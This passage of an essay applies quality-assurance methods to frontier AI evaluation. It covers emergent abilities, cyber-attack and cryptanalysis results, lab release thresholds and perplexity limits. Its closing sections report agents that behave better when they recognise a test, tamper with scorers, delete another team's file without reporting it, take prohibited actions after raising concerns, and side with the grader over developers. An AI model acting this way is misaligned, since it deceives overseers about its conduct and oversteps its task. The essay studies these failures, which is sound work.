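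In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that strict scoring can create the jump. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent. It gets all ten right with probability *p*^10:

0.80^10 ≈ 0.11 and 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

| Accuracy per step | Average steps right | All ten right |
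|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.0 | 0.6% |
| 80% | 8.0 | 11% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

Users of a benchmark that gives credit only for a perfect answer see the last column, where the ability seems to appear suddenly, although the middle column shows steady progress. Small test sets exaggerate the effect. On 100 test items, the model with 60% accuracy per step has about a 55% chance of scoring zero, and its users may conclude that it cannot do the task.

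Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the sudden jump in GPT-3's arithmetic ability came from the scoring rule. When they scored the same answers by how many digits were wrong, the jump became a smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance when only fully correct answers counted. In a large collection of benchmarks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

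Wei and colleagues had already found this explanation incomplete, partly because they also saw jumps on tasks with no intermediate steps that could earn partial credit. Later experiments partly support them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that a tipping point remained on two exam-style benchmarks under continuous scoring. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained small models to add, changing only the random seed, and their results fell into separate clusters even under a continuous measure.

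Strict scoring therefore explains many of the reported jumps but probably not all. Schaeffer and colleagues said they had not shown that emergent abilities are impossible. Schaeffer went further in an article by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, and suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about larger models with unpredictable abilities.

### When only the whole task does harm

Partial credit would give a smoother graph, but that isn't reassuring, because often only the complete task does serious harm. If taking over a company's network requires ten steps, an attacker who completes nine may gain very little. The company needs to know how often an attacker completes all ten.

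The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and took over the whole network in three of its ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. AISI cautions that the simulation had no active defenders, so the result does not show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company.

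Suppose every step were equally hard and each attempt ended at the first failure. An average of 16 steps would then imply a 95.3% chance of success at each step and a 22% chance of finishing. An average of 22 would imply 97.6% and 46%. Raising the success rate at each step by little more than two percentage points would therefore double the number of completed attacks. The observed results, none and three out of ten, are lower than this simple model predicts, but ten attempts are too few to rule it out. An AI model that finishes one attack in five has about an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row, so Opus 4.6's failure to complete any of its ten attempts was weak evidence of safety.

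Schaeffer's argument offers forecasters some help. A team that tracks accuracy on each step of an attack may be able to predict a jump in completed attacks, but only if it already knows which task to break into steps.

### Forecasts need a named ability

The newest forecasting methods also require someone to name the ability first. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random seed and predicted when each would learn to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Howe based the predictions on when each model formed an internal component that this skill relies on, which typically happened about 15% of the training run before the skill appeared. The models formed the component in almost the same order as they gained the skill (a rank correlation of 0.977).

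In a harder test, Howe blocked the models from learning the skill but used a language in which the component was useful for other reasons. The simple signal gave a false alarm in all ten runs, while a stricter one gave none. Howe limits the claim to small models and to named abilities whose internal precursors are known. Nobody has a list of such precursors for breaking codes.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a method that works on larger models. Judges compare two models' written answers on old benchmarks that are easy for both, looking for signs of which model is more capable. The method predicted the abilities of models released about half a year later, but it underestimated the mathematical ability of the reasoning models released in early 2025. Those models reflected the kind of change in training methods that a forecaster would most want to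 be warned about. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also notes that predictions for particular tasks have been much less reliable than predictions of a model's average error on text.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that models of the same size can master a task or fail it completely depending on the random seed used in training, and that larger models succeed more often. If a lab trains one small trial model and it fails the task, another model of the same size might have succeeded.

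### The weakness in HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for checking that a message or website is genuine. Its designers wanted it to withstand future quantum computers and entered it in a selection process run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 14 May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, HAWK was one of nine candidates to advance to the third round, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026). In June, Anthropic told the designers that Mythos Preview had found a weakness in the scheme.

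Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the discovery halves HAWK's effective key strength. For a small version of the scheme, the expected computation needed to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break. Doubling the key size would restore their intended strength, but it would make HAWK too inefficient to compete. NIST now lists the scheme as withdrawn. Nobody had deployed it, so no working system was at risk.

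The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The supervising researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly advised on managing the project.

Experts had missed the weakness in two years of review, but Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week. According to the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), the model applied known tools more thoroughly and invented no fundamentally new mathematics. The result is therefore poor evidence that the model surpasses the best cryptographers, but better evidence that someone outside the specialty, with $100,000 to spend, can now get expert results.

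When Anthropic said in April that it had not deliberately trained the model's security skills, it was referring to flaws in software. The July report covers flaws in the underlying mathematics and does not say whether Anthropic trained the model for that work. It does say that a year earlier language models could not break even the most basic ciphers.

### Starting from the harm

Safety engineers deal with unlisted functions through *hazard analysis*, which starts from a harm and works backwards to its causes. For the vaccine refrigerator, the harm might be that a child receives a spoiled vaccine. The engineers list possible causes, such as a broken compressor, a weekend power cut and a door left ajar. They estimate how likely and how serious each is, then change the design, add a safeguard such as an alarm or, if neither is practical, write a warning.

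Quality assurance professionals also consider *foreseeable misuse*, meaning uses that the manufacturer did not intend but can expect. For example, nurses may keep their lunch in a vaccine refrigerator and open the door more often. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, requires manufacturers to consider such misuse. A manufacturer can also restrict the intended use, for example by excluding vaccines that must stay frozen.

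A hazard analysis of Mythos Preview could have started from the harm of a criminal forging a bank's digital signature. The criminal could steal the bank's key, exploit a programming error or find a flaw in the signature scheme itself. Any cryptographer would name the third route, so the analysis would probably have listed code-breaking before anyone had seen the model do it.

Working back from a possible harm could not have shown whether the model was capable of attacking serious cryptographic schemes. Engineers can use past records to estimate how often a refrigerator's compressor will fail, but there were hardly any records of language models attacking such schemes. A general model also has far more possible harms to consider than a refrigerator does, and it is easy to pick the right one in hindsight.

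Considering foreseeable misuse would have shown that people without security skills might be dangerous too. Carlini and colleagues describe Anthropic engineers without formal security training who asked the model to find flaws overnight and had a working attack by morning. Defining misuse would have been harder, because the researcher who tested HAWK asked for much the same work as an attacker would. The differences are whether anyone relies on the scheme and whether its designers hear of the flaw first.

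Restricting the intended use would have achieved little without technical controls or limits on who could use the model. A clinic follows the refrigerator's instructions because it wants its vaccines to work, but a criminal has no reason to follow a model's instructions for use.

### Looking without a list

The weakness in HAWK was found through open-ended probing, in which experts explore what a model can do without a fixed set of test cases. Carlini and colleagues had turned to this method because Mythos Preview already solved most of their security benchmarks. Looking for unknown flaws also ensures that the model cannot have memorized the answers.

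Such a search is much harder to interpret when it finds nothing. In a second experiment, Anthropic asked the model to improve on known attacks against weakened versions of AES, a widely used cipher. In its first runs, the model stopped and reported that there was nothing easy to find. A tester who stopped there would have recorded that the model lacked the ability. After a researcher repeatedly told it to look for new ideas, the model made the best earlier attack on one weakened version 200 to 800 times faster, though the attack remains completely impractical. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the result was correct.

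Unlike the 299 cracked tablets in the camera test, the experts' questions are not a sample of what the system will handle in use, so nobody can calculate a miss rate from them. A hazard analysis would at least record which harms the testers looked for, how hard they looked and which harms they skipped.

Scaling predictions, which extrapolate from smaller or earlier models, would probably have helped least with HAWK because there was no trend to extend. Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) published *CryptanalysisBench*, which they describe as the first systematic test of cryptanalytic ability, in July, the same month Anthropic announced the HAWK result. Anthropic had earlier measurements of a related skill, turning known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated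 the experiment.

Staged release, in which a lab gives a model to a few users before the public, limits access to a dangerous ability even if nobody has named it. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's skill at attacking software was a primary reason. The restriction also kept the model's code-breaking ability from the public before Anthropic had reported that ability.

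Withholding a model gives only temporary protection, because other developers catch up. CryptanalysisBench includes 49 schemes with known practical attacks. Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, broke 42 of them, and GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, broke 32. These schemes are easier targets than HAWK, but they show that people can still get the general skill from other models when one company withholds its own.

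Once testers have found an ability, a lab can add it to its list of checks. CryptanalysisBench has 191 tasks and scores an attack by running it, so a lab could set an acceptance criterion and repeat the test for every new version, as change control would require. Versions with the same name can differ considerably. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that, about a month after the first evaluation, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten.

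## Frontier labs: deciding whether a model can be released

When a lab finds a dangerous ability in a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, it has to decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published policies for this decision. The policies are based on *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which a lab says it will require stronger safeguards.

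The maker of the tablet camera has to show that its model can find cracks, whereas a lab that wants to release a model without extra safeguards has to show that the model can't do something, so it hopes for low scores. Many habits that make a quality test trustworthy need rethinking when the lab wants the model to fail.

### From threshold to safeguard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a voluntary policy that took effect on 8 July. It has four thresholds:

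- **Known weapons:** the model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe.
- **Novel weapons:** the model can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need in order to develop a new weapon of this kind.
- **Sabotage:** people rely heavily on AI systems that have enough access and independence to make a later global catastrophe much more likely, if the systems acted towards that goal.
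- **Automated research:** the model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress accelerates dramatically because AI is doing the research.

For each threshold, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks every leading developer should do. For known weapons, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones. These include software that blocks dangerous exchanges, rewards for outsiders who find ways around it, exemptions for trusted users, and security against theft of the model. The recommendation for the industry is more demanding. A developer should make "a strong argument" that small groups will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its model.

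Anthropic expects to meet that standard for known weapons but does not guarantee it, and it does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all competitors with such models have strong safeguards that Anthropic has not yet matched.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, and sets two levels for each, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. A group of OpenAI's safety leaders reviews the evidence and advises the company's management, which decides. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described this framework as still the foundation of its approach.

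Both policies resemble a hazard analysis because they start from a harm, identify the ability that would make it likely, and attach a safeguard. A quality professional would expect a test plan next.

### A decision about biological weapons

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model, on 9 November 2026. Before the release, it had to decide whether the model had crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the evidence from the model's system card, the safety document that a lab publishes with a new model.

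The policy describes a threat in which a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs wants to develop a weapon that could do as much damage as COVID-19. Without advanced AI, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model crosses CB-2 if it can stand in for that specialist through the whole project, from design to use.

To test for this, Anthropic had people work with the model on two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare earths. Graders then scored the participants' reports. Some of the results suggest that the model is a powerful assistant. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare earths scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would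 take 15 working days, compared with an earlier estimate of 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

However, no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility with any model so far. According to the system card, Mythos 5.2 was highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it cited papers only superficially related to the problem and overestimated how original its minor variations were.

Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2. It had reached the same conclusion about the previous version in September, "with some uncertainty", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying it out, ultimately make such judgements. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can now use Fable, which has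 strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

The decision seems reasonable because CB-2 is about replacing a specialist, and a model that saves a team two weeks of reading but can't distinguish a good idea from a trivial one has not replaced a specialist. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic's safety decisions, agrees with this one but asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold.

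### The same decision as a quality protocol

| Step | Quality protocol | CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the test | Written intended use | Written description of the threat |
| Choice of tests | In a plan approved beforehand | Left to Anthropic's staff; the policy names no tests |
| Pass mark | Fixed before testing | No published score that would cross the threshold |
| Access to the tests | Under draft Annex 22, developers never see the test data | No rule in the policy that separates trainers from testers |
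| Problems during testing | Investigated as deviations | Reported in the system card |
| Decision | Responsible person compares results with criteria | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer weigh all the evidence |
| Later changes | Assessed, with retesting where necessary | New analysis if a model is significantly more capable |

Without a pass mark, the same results could support either conclusion. Someone could cite the 27 of 32 participants and the jump from 8.4 days to 15 to argue that CB-2 had been crossed, or the 3 out of 10 to argue for releasing the model. Anthropic could have written beforehand, for example, that it would treat CB-2 as crossed if two graders independently gave any report at least 6 for feasibility. The number would be partly arbitrary, like the three-point margin for the feeding tube software, but outsiders could see whether the company kept to it.

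The row on problems during testing matters more here than it would for a refrigerator. Teams in the exercise reported "significant operational issues", which the system card attributes partly to their tools and not necessarily to the model. Faulty tools make a model look less capable. In a drug factory, this kind of error would usually delay a good product, but in a test for dangerous abilities it makes release look safer than it is. A quality team would have to show that the faults had not changed the conclusion, or repair the tools and repeat the exercise.

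The participants' answers are also limited as evidence because they are opinions about what would have happened without the model, given by people who had just spent hours using it. Teams doing the same task without the model would provide a direct comparison.

Anthropic once had stricter rules about who could change the tests. Until October 2024, its policy relied on evaluations specified in advance. In a log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had already replaced the specified tests of autonomy before then with others it considered better. It may well have been right about the new tests. A drug maker could make the same substitution, but it would have to record the reason before running the new tests.

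The policy provides other checks. At least 200 employees see the full version of each Risk Report, a broader assessment that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and about once a year an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed its procedures, though not whether its conclusions were right. Anthropic must get an outside review of the substance only if a report both covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, can also request one. Judged by the 2011 bank guidance, the policy provides a lot of disclosure but not much independent challenge.

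### When a test becomes too easy

If a model gets every item on a test right, the test can't show the limit of the model's ability. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on software, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A model that could barely complete the hardest item would get the same score as one that could do far more damage.

OpenAI turned to other evaluations and to experts. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, these had led the company to conclude the night before that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability in cybersecurity. Under the framework, a model with this ability can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on them when given only a goal.

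On 3 September OpenAI announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold and released it with stronger protections. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) describes a staged release, first to a limited set of organisations and then, within days, to paying ChatGPT users. At first, only a group of testers could use Astra for the most advanced security work. In August, 27 days before the release, OpenAI had announced that it could not rule the ability out and had treated that doubt as a reason for caution, which is the right approach to a dangerous ability. Meeting the threshold did not prevent the release but made it depend on whether the safeguards were adequate, which OpenAI also judged.

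Anthropic has had more trouble judging whether its models can automate research. In February 2026 it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but that confidently ruling out that it had required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a separate report on the risk of Opus 4.6 sabotaging its work, though the policy did not yet require one.

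Anthropic has also revised the threshold. In April it clarified that AI must double the rate of progress in AI's overall abilities, not just researchers' productivity. In July it added that a constant or slowing rate does not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

An example in the policy shows how demanding the definition is. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better methods make each unit of it three times as effective. Together that is a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. If AI speeds up only the improvement in methods, by a factor *s*, the year's gain is

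3 × 3^s

A few days before the release of Mythos 5.2, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If the speed-up applies only to methods, then on these illustrative numbers a factor of 1.9 gives a gain of about 24, or roughly one and a half normal years of progress in one year, which is well short of the threshold. A factor of 3 gives a gain of exactly 81, which reaches the threshold.

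Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected strongly. The calculation suggests that Anthropic's reading of its own rule is defensible. The rule itself is harder to defend, because a lab could have AI doing most of its research and stay below the threshold as long as total progress did not accelerate enough. Anthropic recorded the July revision and gave its reason, as Annex 15 would require of a changed acceptance criterion. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, and they also propose changes to the policy, which the board then approves.

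Better tests may not arrive soon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written by METR's own evaluators, reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Why finding nothing proves little

A test that fails to find an ability is only as informative as its chance of finding that ability in a model that has it. Call this chance *s*, and suppose experts think beforehand that there is a 30% chance the model has the ability. If the test never raises a false alarm, the chance that the model has the ability after a clean result is

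0.3 × (1 − s) / [0.3 × (1 − s) + 0.7]

If a test that finds the ability 95% of the time doesn't detect it, the chance that the model has the ability falls from 30% to about 2%. With a test that finds it 60% of the time, the chance falls only to about 15%, which may be far too high if the ability concerns biological weapons.

The tablet company can measure *s* by showing its camera tablets known to be cracked. A lab looking for a new ability has no model known to have it, so the lab can only guess *s*. It could estimate *s* roughly by training a harmless but equally obscure skill into a model and measuring how often testers who know nothing about the skill find it. The result would still be weak evidence of whether they would find a skill that nobody had thought of.

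How hard testers try also affects the result. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or keeping the best of several attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task 5% of the time. A tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but a criminal who tries 20 times has about a 64% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. Anthropic thought it was unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models, and it began to track the omissions.

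Both labs acknowledge limits to what their tests can show. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra (2026) warns that seeing no failures does not establish reliability. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes and may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

### The case for rules that can change

The labs have a good argument against fixing their tests years ahead. When Anthropic dropped its prespecified evaluations, it said that such tests could miss new risks or flag a model as dangerous well before it was. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one. A rule requiring tests every three months had led staff to repeat evaluations when they could have been improving them. The HAWK result supports this argument, since a test plan written in 2024 would hardly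 have covered new attacks on signature schemes.

The argument justifies changing a test between models, but it doesn't show that a lab can't write down the test and the pass mark a month before using them, or that the lab should revise them after seeing a result.

Anthropic has shown that it can set a target in advance. In February 2026 it planned to build, by January 2027, an automated system that would find ways around its biology filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company reached the goal in October, after comparing the system with reward programmes that ran from April to September. Anthropic judged the result itself, and the target's phrase "more substantial in aggregate" leaves room for interpretation, but readers can compare the claim with the original wording.

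Anthropic's other reason for flexible rules is competition. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its chance to do useful safety research.

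This could be true. A vaccine maker does not face the same problem, because its regulator can stop its competitors too. But a lab that believes its rivals are reckless can use the argument to justify almost any release. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this by requiring both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the report if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

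Critics say both policies are too loose. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's assessments are ultimately "a function of vibes", though the decisions are usually good. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI's sections on safeguards generally don't state how sure the company must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This criticism applies to the Astra release, because that decision depended on the safeguards. With a requirement such as "no more than one successful attack in 1,000 attempts by skilled testers", outsiders would at least know what counts as adequate.

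Anthropic's policy also covers unreleased models that the company uses internally. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that such a model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models it has already analysed.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman disclosed that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September. Both labs are evidently willing to stop even when it is somewhat against their own interests, but an acceptance criterion would stop a release even when the managers wanted to go ahead.

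### One number for every lab

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a simpler kind of limit. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that labs should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Software hides the next fragment of a text (a token, often part of a word), and the model assigns a probability to every possible fragment. If *p* is the probability that it gave to the correct one, then over *N* fragments

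loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p, and perplexity = e^loss

A lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI measures the loss on some of its own code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. With natural logarithms, these losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 37% and 47% for the correct fragment.

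Under the proposal, labs would agree on a series of limits and would not cross the first until their methods of monitoring AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. A quality professional would recognise this as a hold point, where work stops until somebody has shown that the next stage can safely begin. Perplexity is in some ways a suitable measure for setting the limits, because a lab can measure it before the later stages of training, it changes gradually, and unlike ExploitBench it does not become too easy as models improve.

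A measure that has been changing gradually can speed up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. At the old rate, a lab would have needed more than two years to reach a limit 0.05 below its current loss. At the new rate it would need about four months, which leaves little time to improve the monitoring. Some of the acceleration could be a measurement artefact, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects, and OpenAI admits that it measured the loss on a small amount of text.

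Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game and would push labs in a risky direction. The measure covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a lab rewards the model for good results.

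OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 illustrate the objection. Both have a loss of about 0.904, but Anthropic's internal index of ability gives GPT-4o 127 points and o1 142.5. A limit on loss would not distinguish between them. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also have similar scores, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Kaplan warns that labs facing such a limit would rely more on reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

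Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, scores on Epoch's index at fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as scores at the frontier overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, the limit would at best cut the speed of progress by about half. Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially if labs start putting all their effort into the later stages. This finding weakens the proposal but doesn't defeat it, because halving the speed would still greatly help people who need time to improve monitoring.

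The labs' figures are also not comparable, because each lab tests on its own code and may divide text into fragments differently. Suppose one model divides a text into 1,000 fragments with a loss of 0.90 each, for a total of 900. Another model predicts the same text equally well but divides it into 900 longer fragments. Its total loss is also 900, but its loss per fragment is 1.00, so it looks worse.

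Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would remove that distortion. Kaplan also wants outside evaluators working inside the labs, which neither of OpenAI's essays proposed. Such an evaluator could run every lab's models on the same secret text and report the loss per character. The people who train the models wouldn't see the text, but GPT-4o and o1 would presumably still score about the same.

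## Models that respond to being tested

An outside evaluator can hide a test from the people who train a model, but the model may still detect that it is being tested. Neither a refrigerator nor the tablet camera can do that. Quality engineers and machine learning engineers both developed their methods for things that behave the same whether or not anyone is measuring them.

### Checking the thermometer first

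Before testing the vaccine refrigerator, the clinic's team has to show that the sensors it will use are fit for the job. Quality engineers call this qualifying the test equipment. The team calibrates each sensor by comparing its readings with reference temperatures, such as the 0 °C of melting ice.

It also measures *repeatability*, how much the readings vary when the same person measures the same thing several times with the same instrument. Suppose a sensor in a bath at a steady 5 °C gives readings with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C. Nearly all the readings will fall within a band six standard deviations wide, or 0.6 °C. That is 10% of the permitted range, which runs from 2 to 8 °C. Manufacturers commonly treat 10% as the limit for a good instrument.

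This works because the refrigerator doesn't cool harder when it contains a sensor. Putting the sensor in may warm the shelf a little, but the team can measure and allow for that.

Machine learning engineers rely on later cases resembling the test items. If both come at random from the same source, the error rate on the test is a fair estimate of the error rate in use. With an AI agent, this estimate can be wrong even when the task is the same word for word, because the agent may behave differently if it finds clues that someone is testing it, such as an invented company name or a file called "grader".

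Suppose an agent infers that it is in a test in a share *q* of runs. It misbehaves at a rate *a* in those runs and at a rate *b* in the others. The tester then measures

q × a + (1 − q) × b

Suppose the agent's rate is 1% when it suspects a test (*a*) and 20% when it doesn't (*b*). If it recognises 90% of test runs, the measured rate is 2.9%. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real tasks, its rate in use is about 19%. More test runs would only narrow the error bar around 2.9%. The result would also be highly repeatable, so a repeatability check, which can expose a poor thermometer, would not reveal the problem.

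Car regulators have faced this problem. In 2015 US officials announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run their pollution controls fully only during those tests. Measurements on the road had exposed the difference in emissions. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

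### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

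OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%, so rates vary widely even within one company. Small differences mean less, since a model would have only 125 runs if each scenario had one variant, and 0.8% would be a single run.

The high rates are easier to interpret than the low ones. A rate of 62.8% shows that a model cheats even when tested, but a rate of 0.8% could mean either that the model rarely cheats in any setting or that it recognises the test scenarios and behaves better in them. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to prevent contamination, but a model can recognise the style of a test without having seen the items.

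The UK's AISI looked for cheating in its own tests of hacking skill. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or did something explicitly prohibited. AISI used a language model to search each run's reasoning and actions for cheating. This search may have missed some cases, so AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. A Chinese account of the study (茄子, 2026, in *最新安全评估报告*) reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%). Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of the five models, at 7.8%.

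The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, when asked, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out.

Cheating also inflates measurements of ability. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions. With the basic instructions, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. The warning may have reduced cheating by making models follow the rules or by making them more careful about the grader.

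### Changing what a model expects its grader to reward

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader often determines which answers earn a reward. *Reward-seeking* is the tendency to do what the grader seems likely to reward. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows its developer's intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended.

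*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated the two by making the grader and the developer appear to disagree. Simply stating the disagreement in the prompt was unreliable. GPT-5.5, for example, treated such a prompt as a test and wrote its code in the style users preferred.

The researchers instead trained models on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers one way of writing a loop and that users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how AI models behave, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

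gap = (rate of a style when the grader prefers it and users don't) − (rate when users prefer it and the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. To calibrate the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the party each model was trained to please, but on three of four sets of tasks it showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader.

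They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and leadership, the gap changed much less.

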